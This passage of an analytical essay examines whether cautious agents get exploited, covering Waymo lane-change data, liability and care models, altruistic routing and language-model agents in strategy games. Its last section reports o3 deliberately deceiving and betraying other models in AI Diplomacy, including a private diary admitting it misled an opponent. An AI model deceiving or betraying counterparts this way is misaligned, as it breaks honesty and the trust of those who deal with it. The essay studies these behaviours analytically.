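Chung and colleagues studied drivers in ordinary traffic rather than in an experiment. They used the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a collection of 20-second recordings made by the cars of the robotaxi company Waymo in San Francisco, Phoenix and several other American cities. The recordings give the position and speed of the Waymo and of the vehicles its sensors detected. The researchers extracted 7,636 lane changes, leaving out turns and anything inside an intersection. For each one, they looked at the lane-changer and the follower, the vehicle that ended up behind it in the new lane.

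To decide who had cooperated, the researchers then used k-means clustering, which sorts cases into a chosen number of groups so that each case is close to its group's average. They compared lane-changers on ten measures, including how long the move took, how sharply the vehicle crossed the line and how much speed it gained. They compared followers on four, all related to speed and acceleration. They chose two groups for each role and called them cooperative and defective.

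Cooperative lane-changers took 4.6 seconds on average and lost a little speed, while defecting ones took 3.6 seconds and gained 1.4 metres per second. Cooperative followers slowed by 5.0 metres per second (about 11 miles per hour), and defecting followers sped up by 1.5 metres per second.

The published counts let us compare how people treated Waymos with how they treated each other. The last column shows how often the lane-changer defects and the follower makes room, which is the outcome that looks most like exploitation.

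| Lane-changer | Follower | Lane changes | Lane-changer cooperative | Follower cooperative | Lane-changer defects, follower cooperates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Human | 5,397 | 56.9% | 25.5% | 9.4% |
| Human | Waymo | 1,706 | 61.4% | 33.1% | 7.9% |
| Waymo | Human | 533 | 69.0% | 32.5% | 6.6% |

The Waymos were more cooperative than people both when changing lanes and when following, as expected of a cautious agent, but people didn't respond by driving more aggressively. Human lane-changers were cooperative in 61.4% of cases when they moved in front of a Waymo and in 56.9% when they moved in front of another person. Human followers were cooperative in 32.5% of cases when a Waymo moved in front of them and in 25.5% when a person did. With this many lane changes, chance alone is unlikely to explain either difference.

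Human followers seem to have responded to how the other vehicle changed lanes. When a Waymo changed lanes cooperatively, the follower cooperated in 37.5% of cases, compared with 28.3% when a human did. When the lane-changer defected, the follower cooperated in about 21% of cases for a Waymo and 22% for a human. However, the followers' cooperation may have led to the cooperative lane changes, because a lane-changer can take its time once the follower has made room.

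### Why the lane changes don't settle the matter

These percentages don't control for the situation. If Waymos leave longer gaps than people do, drivers have plenty of room to move in front of them gently. Those drivers then count as cooperative, even if they chose that spot because of the gap. Drivers who exploit Waymos this way would change lanes in front of them more often, but not more roughly. That is hard to measure with this dataset, because a Waymo made every recording, so Waymos are overrepresented among the following vehicles.

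The labels are also debatable, as Chung and colleagues acknowledge. A follower that brakes for a queue ahead can be labelled cooperative, and one that keeps its speed because it has ample room can be labelled a defector. More importantly for a cautious agent, the label doesn't separate a concession from braking that safety requires. A follower loses speed whether it eases off to let another vehicle in or has to brake because one has cut in, so both tend to be labelled cooperative.

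The study also includes only completed lane changes, so it leaves out cases where a Waymo signals for half a minute and nobody lets it in. Refusing to let a cautious car in is probably the most familiar way drivers take advantage of it, and Chung and colleagues call for data on such failed attempts. They also warn of inaccuracies in the dataset and present their work mainly as a method. The dataset first appeared in 2021, when far fewer drivers had had the chance to learn how Waymos behave.

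### Estimating what drivers wanted

To find out which games the drivers were playing, Chung and colleagues had to estimate payoffs that nobody can observe. They described each situation just before the lane change by 11 measures, such as the gaps and relative speeds, and assumed that each driver usually, but not always, chooses the better option. In their model, the probability that a driver cooperates is

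1 / (1 + e^(−*λ*(*U*<sub>C</sub> − *U*<sub>D</sub>))).

Here *U*<sub>C</sub> and *U*<sub>D</sub> are the average payoffs from cooperating and defecting, given how likely the other side is to cooperate. *λ* measures how consistently the driver picks the option with the higher payoff. If *λ* is 0, the driver is equally likely to pick either option, and if it is large, the driver almost always picks the better one. The researchers set the payoff for mutual defection to 0 and chose the other values to best fit the observed behavior.

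Human followers appeared more consistent towards Waymos (*λ* = 2.35) than towards other people (1.87), as did human lane-changers. The model predicted the overall amount of cooperation well but individual encounters only moderately well. Its payoffs are preferences inferred from drivers' choices, not measurements of time saved or crashes avoided.

A lane change counted as a social dilemma for a vehicle if that vehicle preferred mutual cooperation to mutual defection but had a motive to defect, from greed or fear. Of the 7,636 lane changes, about 4% were dilemmas for the lane-changer and 11% for the follower. Most of these were Prisoner's Dilemmas or Stag Hunts. Chicken occurred only 4 times for lane-changers and 54 times for followers.

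The follower faced a dilemma more often when one of the vehicles was a Waymo. According to the published counts, this happened in 9% of encounters between two human drivers, 15% when a Waymo was following, and 17% when a human was following a Waymo that changed lanes. So people following a Waymo may more often have had a reason not to let it in, but they still cooperated more. No encounter with a Waymo involved a dilemma for both vehicles at once. Symmetrical games in which both sides feel the same temptation are therefore a rather poor description of an ordinary lane change, where one driver wants to move over and the other can make room.

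Few of the lane changes in this dataset were games of Chicken, where mutual defection is the worst outcome, partly because of what the researchers counted as defection. Both vehicles defected in 32% of all lane changes, but these were not crashes. Typically, one vehicle moved over briskly and the other kept its speed. If both had refused to give way, the result would have been either a collision, which is very rare, or no lane change, which the study leaves out. Merging could therefore still be a game of Chicken.

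### A simulation in which cooperation grew

Chung and colleagues then simulated drivers copying successful strategies. They placed 400 vehicles on a grid and assigned each an initial strategy, to cooperate or to defect. At each step, the program picked one of the real situations at random, and every vehicle played it with its neighbours in both roles. Each vehicle could then copy a neighbour of its own type, human-driven or automated, and was more likely to do so if the neighbour had earned more. At the start, 51% of AVs and 42% of human-driven vehicles cooperated.

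After 200 steps, cooperation in the whole population had risen whether AVs made up 20%, 50% or 80% of it. When vehicles interacted with neighbours up to three cells away, all 20 runs ended in complete cooperation. But when AVs made up 20% of the traffic and the vehicles stayed in place, the AVs' own rate of cooperation hardly changed, probably because few of them had another AV nearby to copy.

This result is more encouraging than that of the hawk–dove model, where adaptive vehicles use up whatever room the cautious ones create. The difference comes from the payoffs. Most of the situations the program sampled were not dilemmas, so a vehicle's own interest often conflicted little with cooperation. If the estimated payoffs are about right, courtesy can spread in this kind of traffic without drivers being altruistic.

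The dataset contains no encounters between two AVs, so the researchers' simulation assumed that an AV gets the same payoffs from meeting another AV as from meeting a person. The most optimistic results for AVs come from the setting where AVs make up 80% of traffic, in which about 64% of random pairs consist of two AVs. The assumption would be wrong if one maker's aggressive AV had learned to exploit another maker's cautious AV, and the recordings could not show this.

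News reports have not yet filled this gap. Motor1's *‘The Light Turns Green And The Waymos Won’t Move’* describes a woman who was stuck behind two Waymos at a traffic light for 50 minutes before she called the police. Both cars belonged to the same company, and they could have stalled for many reasons other than each cautiously waiting for the other.

### Smaller gaps around AVs

Some field tests point more towards exploitation than the lane changes do. Chung and colleagues describe a 2022 experiment by Soni, Reddy and colleagues in which 18 drivers met AVs and human-driven vehicles on the road. The drivers accepted smaller gaps and kept shorter headways around the AVs, although they didn't differ significantly in how they followed the vehicle ahead. A driver who pulls into a smaller gap relies more on the other vehicle to adjust, as we would expect from someone taking advantage of a car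 that reliably brakes.

This doesn't necessarily contradict the Waymo data. Chung and colleagues didn't use gap size to label lane-changers as cooperative or defective, but treated it as part of the situation before the lane change. A driver who moves smoothly into a tight gap in front of a Waymo could therefore count as cooperative in their study and as an exploiter in the field test. Eighteen volunteers are too few to show how drivers in general behave, but gap size is probably the better measure of whether people take advantage of an AV's caution.

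Shorter distances behind an AV are harder to interpret. Zhang, Masoud and Masoud (2023), also summarized by Chung and colleagues, found in larger traffic datasets that people followed AVs more closely and at a steadier distance than they followed human-driven cars. Drivers gain little at the AV's expense by following it closely, and may do so because they trust its smooth driving. In another field experiment, with nine drivers, following an AV led to steadier traffic and a lower crash risk.

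Drivers can treat an AV differently from a human-driven car only if they know that it is an AV. In field experiments by Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2020), people followed an AV differently only when they could recognise it by sight. Karpus and colleagues cite similar laboratory results, in which an algorithm could get people to cooperate over repeated rounds until they learned that it was a machine. To take advantage of an AV's caution, drivers must also know that it is cautious, which they can judge from the maker's reputation if nearly all the AVs in a city come from one maker.

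### Makers turn down the caution

In the LMU Munich announcement, Karpus asked whether self-driving cars should become less polite in order to be useful, if people won't let them join from a side road. Waymo has since made its cars less polite, to some extent. Bindley (2025) reports in *Waymo’s Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* that Waymos used to wait if they reached a stop sign at the same time as another car, and would reliably let in a driver who needed to get round an obstruction. Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management at Waymo, told her that the company had been trying to make its cars "confidently assertive" because it needed to do so to expand in San Francisco's busy traffic.

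Some of the changes that witnesses described to Bindley have more to do with concessions than others. At a four-way stop, one Waymo set off at the same time as the car beside it instead of waiting its turn. Waymos now cross a double yellow line to pass a stopped delivery truck, which takes nothing from other road users as long as the other lane is clear. Another Waymo began to accelerate as soon as a pedestrian had passed its front. SFist's *It's Not Your Imagination* (2025) had reported similar rolling starts at crosswalks some months earlier. These starts come closer to the safety floor because they reduce a margin that protects pedestrians.

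Ludwick attributed the change to overly passive vehicles disrupting traffic, not to drivers bullying them. The change therefore shows that Waymo saw drawbacks to excessive caution, but it's weak evidence that anyone was exploiting that caution. A car that waits behind a double-parked van loses time even if every other driver is courteous. One regular passenger told Bindley that she had avoided taking Waymos downtown because they weren't agile enough, and that she now finds them at least as good as an Uber driver. Passengers like her can give a company reason to make its cars more assertive even if no drivers are exploiting them.

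Greater assertiveness had not obviously made Waymos dangerous by the end of 2025. The company reported 91% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers would have had, over 100 million driverless miles. Many of those miles predate the change, so the figure is weak evidence about the safety of the new style.

Tesla lets drivers choose a driving profile for its Full Self-Driving system, which still requires them to stay alert. The profiles include two gentle ones, "Sloth" and "Chill", and a fast one, "Mad Max". Zipper writes in *How Tesla’s ‘Mad Max mode’ raises concerns for self-driving car safety* that Tesla offered Mad Max briefly in 2018 and brought it back in October 2025. In one video, a car using it reached 82 mph as it passed a 65 mph sign. Shepardson reported for Reuters that Tesla reposted a description of the mode as weaving through traffic at an incredible pace.

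A profile like this lets the owner select aggressive driving on a screen and get a quicker journey. The company also has less reason to limit the car's aggression if somebody else pays for the crashes. Tesla maintains that the driver is liable, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road-safety regulator, told reporters that the driver is fully responsible. Philip Koopman, a specialist in autonomous driving, objected to this, telling Zipper that the company decides to break the law while the driver suffers the consequences. Courts may shift some of the cost back to the company. In August 2025, a Florida jury awarded $243 million against Tesla over a death involving Autopilot, its less advanced system, and Tesla appealed.

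NHTSA asked Tesla for information about Mad Max soon after the relaunch. Zipper calls this an investigation, but in the statement Shepardson quotes, the agency said only that it was in contact with Tesla to learn more. Earlier the same month, it had opened a formal investigation into Full Self-Driving in general, covering 2.9 million vehicles, after 58 reports of traffic violations, including 14 crashes. The agency declined to tell Zipper how its Mad Max inquiry was going. *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones* (Lambert, 2026) reports that by October 2026 the agency was also reviewing a petition claiming that Tesla's Robotaxis, a fleet of about 1,000 vehicles, speed in active school zones.

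Regulators have also restricted Waymo. On November 6, 2026, one of its cars came up behind California Highway Patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic while a crew cleared debris from a freeway. Potter, in *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well*, describes how the car edged towards an opening, hesitated, and returned to its lane after officers closed the gap. California then banned Waymo from its freeways, citing several incidents, and the company suspended freeway trips nationwide. According to Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, it also issued a recall over closed freeway lanes and intersections where police direct traffic, and is fixing the problem with a software update. The car may have misunderstood the roadblock rather than tried to jump the queue, so the episode can't confidently be attributed to assertiveness. But a car that edges into openings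 will make more mistakes of this kind than an overcautious one that stays put.

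## Do others take less care when an AI takes more?

A more careful AI can make the people and agents around it less careful, because it removes some of the danger that kept them alert. Whether everyone ends up safer depends on how much of the AI's extra care the others cancel out. In the simplest model they cancel all of it, up to a point, but in more detailed models they usually cancel only part.

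### When one side's care replaces the other's

Suppose an AI takes care *y* and its counterpart takes care *x*, and that a unit of care cuts the danger by the same proportion whichever side supplies it. Each side then bears an expected loss of

*L* · e^(−(*x* + *y*))

and pays *c* for each unit of its own care. The counterpart keeps adding care until a little more would cost as much as it saves, which happens when the expected loss has fallen to *c*. Its best response is therefore

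*x* = ln(*L*/*c*) − *y*,

or zero if that is negative. With *L* = 100 and *c* = 10, ln(*L*/*c*) is 2.3.

| AI's care | Counterpart's care | Total care | Loss to each side | AI's loss plus cost of care | Counterpart's loss plus cost of care |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 10 | 10 | 33 |
| 1 | 1.3 | 2.3 | 10 | 20 | 23 |
| 2.3 | 0 | 2.3 | 10 | 33 | 10 |
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 5 | 35 | 5 |

Each unit of care the AI adds, up to 2.3 units, moves a cost of 10 from the counterpart to the AI and makes nobody safer. Beyond that, additional care from the AI reduces the danger.

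The two payment-checking agents from the first section fit this model. A check that catches nine errors in ten counts as 2.3 units of care, because e^(−2.3) is 0.1. The first check costs 23 and cuts each side's loss from 100 to 10. A second check also costs 23 but saves its owner only another 9, so an owner who skips it isn't necessarily lazy or hostile.

It may even be efficient for the counterpart to take less care. Since each unit of care protects both sides, their combined cost is lowest when total care is ln(2*L*/*c*), or 3 units. An AI that counted both sides' losses would supply all 3 units itself, and the combined cost would fall from 43 to 40. If care cost the AI only 2 per unit, even a selfish AI would supply 3.9 units, and each side's loss would fall to 2. There would then be little reason to insist that the counterpart supply some of the care, since each unit would cost it five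 times as much.

The model assumes that the counterpart knows how careful the AI is. If the AI supplies 1 unit of care and the counterpart believes it supplies 2.3, the counterpart takes no care and the loss is 37 instead of 10. People seem to make this mistake with the software in their own cars. *The Dynamics of Attention across Automated and Manual Driving Modes* (2026) cites research showing that drivers watch the road less when assistance systems are on, and gives the fatal 2018 crash of an Uber test car in Arizona as an example of what this can lead to. A driver and the software in one car share a journey, so this is only indirect evidence about how people treat other people's AVs.

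An AI can't safely get its counterpart to pay attention again by taking less care itself. If it dropped from 1 unit of care to none, the loss would rise from 10 to 27 and stay there until the counterpart noticed. Care of this kind belongs in the safety floor, and it is better to penalize the counterpart's carelessness in some other way.

### When care has to be matched

Sometimes one side's care does little without the other's. Suppose two companies connect their computer systems, and an intruder can enter both through the less protected one. The loss to each is *L* · e^(−min(*x*, *y*)), where min(*x*, *y*) is the lower of the two care levels.

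The counterpart's best response is now to match the AI's care, up to the same limit of 2.3. If the AI raises its care from 1 unit to 2, the counterpart does too, and the sum of the counterpart's loss and cost of care falls from 47 to 34. If the AI takes no care, the counterpart has no reason to take any. This is a Stag Hunt, like checking messages for forgery.

Competition between countries may partly have this structure. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), countries may have to trade off progress in AI against safety measures that slow it down, particularly if they think others are not adopting comparable measures. One country's caution would then reduce the disadvantage to the next of being cautious. But a government could also see a rival's caution as a chance to get ahead, which would make the game a Prisoner's Dilemma.

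### Drivers, a manufacturer and a lawmaker

Care on the road is mostly of the first kind, since either driver can prevent many collisions alone. Di, Chen and Talley (2020), in *Liability Design for Autonomous Vehicles and Human-Driven Vehicles*, built a game with three layers to study it. A lawmaker sets the standards of care that decide who pays for a crash. A single manufacturer then chooses how good its AVs' sensors are, which fixes how careful the AVs are. Finally, each human driver decides how attentive to be, and can choose one level for AVs and another for human drivers. In the main version, the probability of a crash between an AV with care *c*<sub>A</sub> and a driver with care *c*<sub>H</sub> is

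1 / (10*c*<sub>A</sub> + 10*c*<sub>H</sub> + 1).

The lawmaker chooses *k*, the ratio of the standard for human drivers to the standard for AVs. If an AV and a driver have been equally careful, the driver pays *k*/(*k* + 1) of the loss. That is half when *k* is 1, five sixths when it is 5 and one sixth when it is 0.2. When *k* is 1, a driver who takes half as much care as the AV pays two thirds. Taking less care therefore increases what the driver pays, which it did not do in the simple model.

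Di and colleagues say that moral hazard occurs when a road user takes less care because others take more or because the road has become safer. Economists usually use the term more narrowly. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) defines it as the weaker incentive to take care once an insurer bears the risk, and lists remedies such as deductibles and monitoring. An insured driver pays less for a crash but is in as much danger as before, whereas a driver among careful AVs is in less danger, so taking somewhat less care may be sensible.

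With *k* fixed at 1, drivers in the model took less care around AVs as AVs went from a tiny share of traffic to about 70%. Over the same range, the manufacturer made its AVs more careful because it was paying for more crashes. Beyond 70%, both trends reversed slightly. Drivers were always more careful with each other than with AVs, and Di and colleagues assumed that their care towards each other stayed constant.

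The total crash rate still fell as the share of AVs grew, so human drivers offset only part of the benefit of the AVs' extra care. Crashes between AVs and human drivers were most common when each made up half of the traffic, mainly because the two meet most often then. The chance of a crash in each meeting kept falling until AVs made up 70% of the traffic.

Like the drivers, the manufacturer in Di and colleagues' model was willing to cut back on safety. It bought worse sensors when drivers' care was more effective at preventing crashes. It also did so when AVs had their own lanes and no longer met human drivers, and separate lanes led to more crashes than shared ones until AVs made up about 60% of traffic. In another version of the model, the manufacturer cared far more about the price of sensors than about crashes. Drivers then had to be more careful than the AVs, and adding AVs made the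 roads more dangerous until AVs made up about 40% of traffic.

### Which liability rule restores care?

A stricter standard for human drivers makes them more careful, but it also lets the manufacturer take less care. At *k* = 5, drivers took more care than at *k* = 0.2, although their care still declined as AVs spread. At *k* = 0.2, drivers never took much care, while the AVs were very careful.

In the model, the rule that minimizes the total cost of crashes and precautions is stricter with drivers while AVs are rare and stricter with AVs once they make up more than half of traffic. Di and colleagues conclude that a well-designed rule helps to prevent moral hazard, but their results support this only while AVs are in the minority. Once AVs are the majority, drivers take less care under the cost-minimizing rule than under equal standards, because AVs can provide safety at lower cost.

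The rule that left drivers least careful could also produce the fewest crashes. In one version, public worry about AV crashes reduced the number of AVs on the road. A rule five times stricter with AVs than with drivers then gave AVs 36% of traffic and the lowest crash rate. The opposite rule kept drivers most attentive, but it gave AVs 28% of traffic and the highest crash rate.

These results come from equations, not observations of drivers, and the sizes of the effects deserve little trust. To match the model to real traffic, Di and colleagues divided 69 crashes by 8,295 incidents and reported 0.08, when the correct figure is 0.008. This may be a misprint, but if they used 0.08 in the model, its human drivers crash ten times too often. For Waymo's cars, they counted each time a human had to take over as an encounter, which is a crude substitute. Since the model has only one manufacturer,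 it can't show whether a manufacturer would cut its own precautions in response to a rival's careful AVs.

### Rules that bind only one side

Something similar can happen between companies that build an AI product in stages. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a company that creates a general-purpose AI and a specialist that adapts it for a particular use. Each can pay to make the product safer, and they share the revenue, which grows as the product gets safer.

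Suppose revenue is 4 per unit of safety, the two companies split it equally, and adding safety costs each company the square of the amount it adds. Without regulation, each adds 1 unit, so the product has a safety of 2 and each company earns 3. Now suppose a regulator requires the specialist to deliver a safety of at least 1.8. The creator can add nothing, knowing that the specialist must supply the whole 1.8. The creator's profit rises to 3.6, the specialist's falls to 0.36, and the product is less safe than without the rule.

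Minimum standards for both companies solve the problem. If the creator must supply at least 1.1 and the finished product must reach 2.2, each company adds 1.1 and earns 3.19. Both earn more than they would without regulation, because each can count on the other's contribution.

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) found no such backfiring in a model where several specialists compete and bargain with the creator over fees. A minimum standard raised investment in safety whether it applied to the creator or to the specialists, although a strict one could drive the creator out of the market. Tsoy attributes the difference to Laufer and colleagues' model, which simplifies costs and leaves out competition and detailed bargaining. The creator could still invest too little in Tsoy's model, because the fees don't fully repay it for the benefit to its customers. Tsoy considers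 only lower-impact errors, so it would be unwise to rely on the result where one failure could be catastrophic. A minimum standard for both sides is the more cautious choice, since it works even if one side would otherwise cut back.

### Weighing other people's interests

So far the AI has been careful for its own sake or because a rule required it. Engineers can also program an AV to care about other road users. They often use social value orientation (SVO), a measure from psychology that expresses the balance between one's own reward and other people's as an angle *φ*. The agent maximises

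cos *φ* × own reward + sin *φ* × others' reward.

At an angle of 0°, an agent considers only itself, at 45° it weighs itself and others equally, and at 90° it considers only others. Negative angles describe competitive agents. At −45°, an agent ranks outcomes by its own reward minus its counterpart's. This is the scoring rule that made pushing the best choice whatever the other vehicle did.

If the other vehicle yields at the merge in the first table, an agent scores 2 cos *φ* for pushing and cos *φ* + sin *φ* for yielding. It therefore yields only if its angle *φ* is above 45°, and the two scores tie at exactly 45°. If the other vehicle pushes, the agent yields at any angle from 0° to 90°. So a higher angle makes an AV more considerate towards gentle drivers but doesn't help it resist pushy ones.

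Valiente, Toghi and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness and Adaptability of Reinforcement Learning based Cooperative Autonomous Driving*, argue that neither pure selfishness (0°) nor pure altruism (90°) is best for traffic as a whole. A purely altruistic autonomous vehicle (AV) ignores its own passengers, who are part of the traffic too. The researchers also warn that overly conservative AVs are vulnerable to aggressive drivers, especially at intersections.

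Ozkan and Ma (2021), in *Socially Compatible Control Design of Automated Vehicle in Mixed Traffic*, simulated a human driver following an AV whose angle set how much weight it gave to that driver's interests. The driver was a computer model fitted to a person's behavior in a driving simulator. The egoistic AV (0°) tried only to keep a steady time gap to the car in front. The prosocial AV (45°) also tried to let the driver behind travel close to the speed limit.

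| | Egoistic AV | Prosocial AV |
|---|---|---|
| AV's gap to the car in front | 23.28 m (1.62 s) | 19.91 m (1.29 s) |
| Driver's gap to the AV | 31.63 m (2.17 s) | 15.34 m (1.08 s) |

The driver followed the prosocial AV at about half the distance, and people have followed real AVs more closely too. The simulation can't show that this was moral hazard, because its model of the driver includes comfort, speed and distance but not attention, so the driver can't become careless. The driver probably came closer because the AV no longer held it up, and the AV itself drove closer to the car ahead. Ozkan and Ma suggest that a courteous AV may earn the driver's trust, but their model doesn't represent trust. Whatever the reason, a gap of 1.08 seconds leaves little time to react.

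The effect on traffic as a whole was much smaller. In five further runs based on recorded trips from a Californian freeway, the prosocial AV reduced the average gap between vehicles by only 4–6%. Ozkan and Ma count shorter gaps as a benefit because more cars fit on the road, though a safety engineer might well consider them a drawback.

### Taking the slow road

An altruistic AV can also choose its route for other people's benefit. This is purely a concession, since a longer route protects nobody from a crash. In the standard example, from the economist Arthur Pigou, two roads connect the same towns. The wide road always takes 1 hour. The narrow road's travel time in hours equals the share of all traffic that uses it, so it takes half an hour if half the cars use it.

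Selfish drivers all take the narrow road because it is never slower than the wide one, so every trip takes an hour. If half of them took each road, the average travel time would be at its lowest, 0.75 hours. In a second case, some of the vehicles are altruistic autonomous vehicles that minimise everyone's total travel time.

| Altruistic share | Time for selfish drivers | Average time for altruists | Average for everyone |
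|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | – | 1 |
| 25% | 0.75 | 1 | 0.81 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 75% | 0.5 | 0.83 | 0.75 |
| 100% | – | 0.75 | 0.75 |

When half the traffic is altruistic, selfish drivers get the entire benefit. The altruists are no worse off than when everyone was selfish, but any one of them could halve its journey time by switching to the narrow road. A buyer choosing between two otherwise identical AVs would therefore have a reason to prefer the selfish one.

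The altruists may not achieve even this much. Suppose the wide road takes only 0.8 hours. With selfish drivers alone, 80% take the narrow road and 20% the wide one, and everyone needs 0.8 hours. If 10% of the vehicles become altruistic and take the wide road, an equal number of selfish drivers leave it for the narrow one, and everyone's journey still takes 0.8 hours. The altruists make a difference only when they exceed 20% of traffic, because by then no selfish drivers are left on the wide road to switch to the narrow one. This corresponds to a case of the care model in which others fully cancel the extra effort up to a threshold.

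Wang, He and Li (2026), in *When Altruism Meets Autonomy*, found such a threshold in a model of a highway where an entrance lies just before an exit. Cars going straight on can stay in the lane where others merge and leave, or move over to avoid them. In the example, coordinated altruistic AVs had no effect on total delay until they made up about 60% of traffic, and delay was lowest at about 70%. Wang and colleagues attribute the lack of effect below 60% to selfish drivers exploiting the AVs. But in their model the AVs are no better or worse off in that range, so their altruism is wasted rather than exploited. Beyond 60%, total delay falls while the AVs become considerably worse off, which fits free-riding better.

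Altruistic routing can even slow traffic down. Yi and Wei (2026), in *Routing Equilibrium in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic Networks with Altruistic Autonomous Agents*, give conditions for each outcome, using standard formulas for how travel time grows with traffic:

- It never does harm if no route carries more human drivers than it did before the AVs arrived. This always holds where drivers only choose between parallel roads from one junction to the next, as in Pigou's example.
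- It changes nothing if all routes take equally long when empty, because selfish and altruistic vehicles then rank them in the same order.
- A small number of altruistic AVs does harm if they take a route that no human driver uses, and the extra time they spend on it exceeds what everyone else saves once human drivers have adjusted their routes. Yi and Wei prove this for travel times that rise in a straight line with traffic, under some further technical conditions.

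In one network with a long direct road and several shorter connections, total travel time rose as the share of altruistic autonomous vehicles (AVs) grew to about 5%, then began to fall. Each AV took the detour that would help most if everyone else kept their routes, but the human drivers changed theirs in response. A controller that anticipated this response could avoid the increase, since it could always have its AVs choose routes like everyone else. The AVs in Wang and colleagues' model do anticipate it, so total delay never rises.

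### Competing fleets

A company has little reason to sell altruistic AVs if they give their own passengers slower journeys. *When Competition Helps* (Geffner, Karpas and Tennenholtz, 2025) examines whether companies that care only about their own customers could still share Pigou's roads efficiently. Each day, every company sends half of its cars along each road, rotating them so that every customer averages 0.75 hours. If too many cars appear on the narrow road, all the companies route more selfishly for several days and then return to the even split.

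This works if every company controls less than a quarter of the traffic and cares enough about future journeys. It can't work if there are only two companies, or if one controls more than half the traffic, unless companies are willing to punish others in ways that also hurt themselves.

A large company suffers from the congestion it causes, so it has less reason to crowd the narrow road. When *n* companies of equal size each route their cars in their own interest, *n*/(*n* + 1) of all traffic takes that road. With two companies, the share is two thirds, so a customer who ignores instructions and takes the narrow road every day needs 0.67 hours even during the punishment, less than the 0.75 hours for obeying. With four companies, the same customer needs 0.8 hours, so disobeying is slower than obeying. Small companies can credibly threaten to stop conceding because most of the resulting delay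 falls on other companies' customers. The threat concerns only who gets the faster road, so it doesn't affect the safety floor.

Geffner and colleagues prove this only for Pigou's two roads and conjecture that similar thresholds exist elsewhere. They also assume that human drivers take the same routes whatever the fleets do. If some people still use the slower road, as in the version where it takes 0.8 hours, they would switch to the faster one as soon as the fleets made room, and the companies would gain nothing from giving up their places on it.

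## Do language-model agents exploit more restrained ones?

Language-model agents have profited from other agents' restraint in some experiments, mostly where only one side could win or the victim couldn't check the facts. Where agents met many times and could retaliate, aggressive ones usually earned less than cooperative ones. Price negotiations are harder to judge because the agents that got the worst deals were often weaker models, and poor bargaining can look like restraint.

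### Games with one winner

An early example is *AI Diplomacy*, a version of the board game Diplomacy that Every launched in June 2025. Seven language models each command one of the great powers of Europe in 1901, and the first to hold 18 of the 34 supply centres wins. Before each round of moves, a model can send up to five private or public messages. The models then submit their orders in secret. A unit often needs an ally's support to overpower an opponent, so a model has to win trust to advance. It can then break that trust before anyone can respond.

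According to Firstpost's *What if chatbots do the diplomacy*, OpenAI's o3 won most of the 15 runs and Gemini 2.5 Pro won one. In one game, o3 persuaded Claude to desert its ally Gemini 2.5 Pro with the prospect of a four-way draw, then eliminated Claude and won. In another, o3 wrote in its private diary that it had deliberately misled Germany, played by Gemini 2.5 Pro. *AI Diplomacy*, the makers' launch post on Product Hunt, reports that Claude Opus 4 refused to betray anyone, even when it was losing. That is hard to reconcile with Claude deserting Gemini, unless a different Claude model played in that game.

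Claude lost to o3 because it believed a false promise, not because it refused to make one. An agent can keep its own promises and still guard its borders in case its counterpart breaks a promise. Such an agent might still have lost to o3, but it would have been much harder to exploit.

Diplomacy also rewards betrayal unusually well. Only the winner gets anything, a kind of relative scoring that Hammond and colleagues warn could favour aggression. A model that prefers peace is pursuing an aim the rules don't reward. At a merge or in a sale, by contrast, both sides can benefit.

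The games can't show how much of o3's success came from deceit and how much from better planning. *So Long Sucker*, a report on a four-player game in which a player must eventually betray its allies to win, has the same problem. One reader objected that the leaderboard pitted Gemini against three small open models, with win rates of 90%, 10%, 0% and 0%. Such a lopsided result probably reflects the models' relative ability more than the rewards of betrayal.

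### When the other side can retaliate

In *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) assigned temperaments to agents instead of observing them. They asked ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies for a Prisoner's Dilemma lasting 1,000 rounds. ChatGPT-4o then turned each strategy into a program. In every round, each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets nothing.

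The researchers used three kinds of prompt. "Default" asked for a strategy, "Refine" had the model criticize and rewrite its strategy, and "Prose" described a situation such as a trade negotiation without using the language of game theory. For each prompt, each model wrote 25 strategies of each temperament. The table shows the average points per round.

| Model and prompt | Aggressive, facing cooperative | Cooperative, facing aggressive | Aggressive, facing aggressive | Cooperative, facing cooperative |
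|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o, Default | 2.09 | 1.55 | 1.81 | 3.00 |
| ChatGPT-4o, Refine | 2.57 | 2.53 | 2.20 | 2.99 |
| ChatGPT-4o, Prose | 2.29 | 2.08 | 1.65 | 2.82 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Default | 1.42 | 1.41 | 1.56 | 2.99 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Refine | 2.18 | 2.10 | 1.87 | 2.86 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Prose | 2.24 | 2.02 | 1.64 | 2.64 |

In every row, the aggressive strategies scored more than the cooperative ones they faced, but less than cooperative strategies scored with each other. An owner would therefore choose aggression to beat the other side, but usually not to earn as many points as possible.

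Aggressive strategies earned so little because the cooperative ones retaliated. Most of the cooperative strategies began by cooperating and then roughly copied the other side's last move, an approach known as tit-for-tat. A constant defector would have earned 5 points a round against a strategy that cooperated unconditionally, and the cooperator would have earned nothing. The experiment therefore shows how well conditional caution resists exploitation, but provides little evidence about agents that give way to everybody.

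Retaliation also changes the game the owners are playing. Each round is a Prisoner's Dilemma, but choosing a Default strategy for all 1,000 rounds is a Stag Hunt. Two cooperative strategies get the best result, and a cooperative strategy facing an aggressive one gets the worst. The Refine and Prose prompts remove the dilemma, because the cooperative strategy earns more than the aggressive one against either type of opponent.

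Willis and colleagues then let successful strategies spread through a population of 12. After every player had met every other, the program copied one player, favouring those with the most points, and the copy replaced a player picked at random. This continued until only one temperament remained. If temperament made no difference, aggression would take over in 33% of runs when the three temperaments started in equal numbers, and in 67% when eight of the 12 started aggressive. In the versions with noise, each move had a 10% chance of flipping to its opposite.

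| Model and prompt | Aggression takes over, equal start | Same, with noise | Aggression takes over, mostly aggressive start | Same, with noise |
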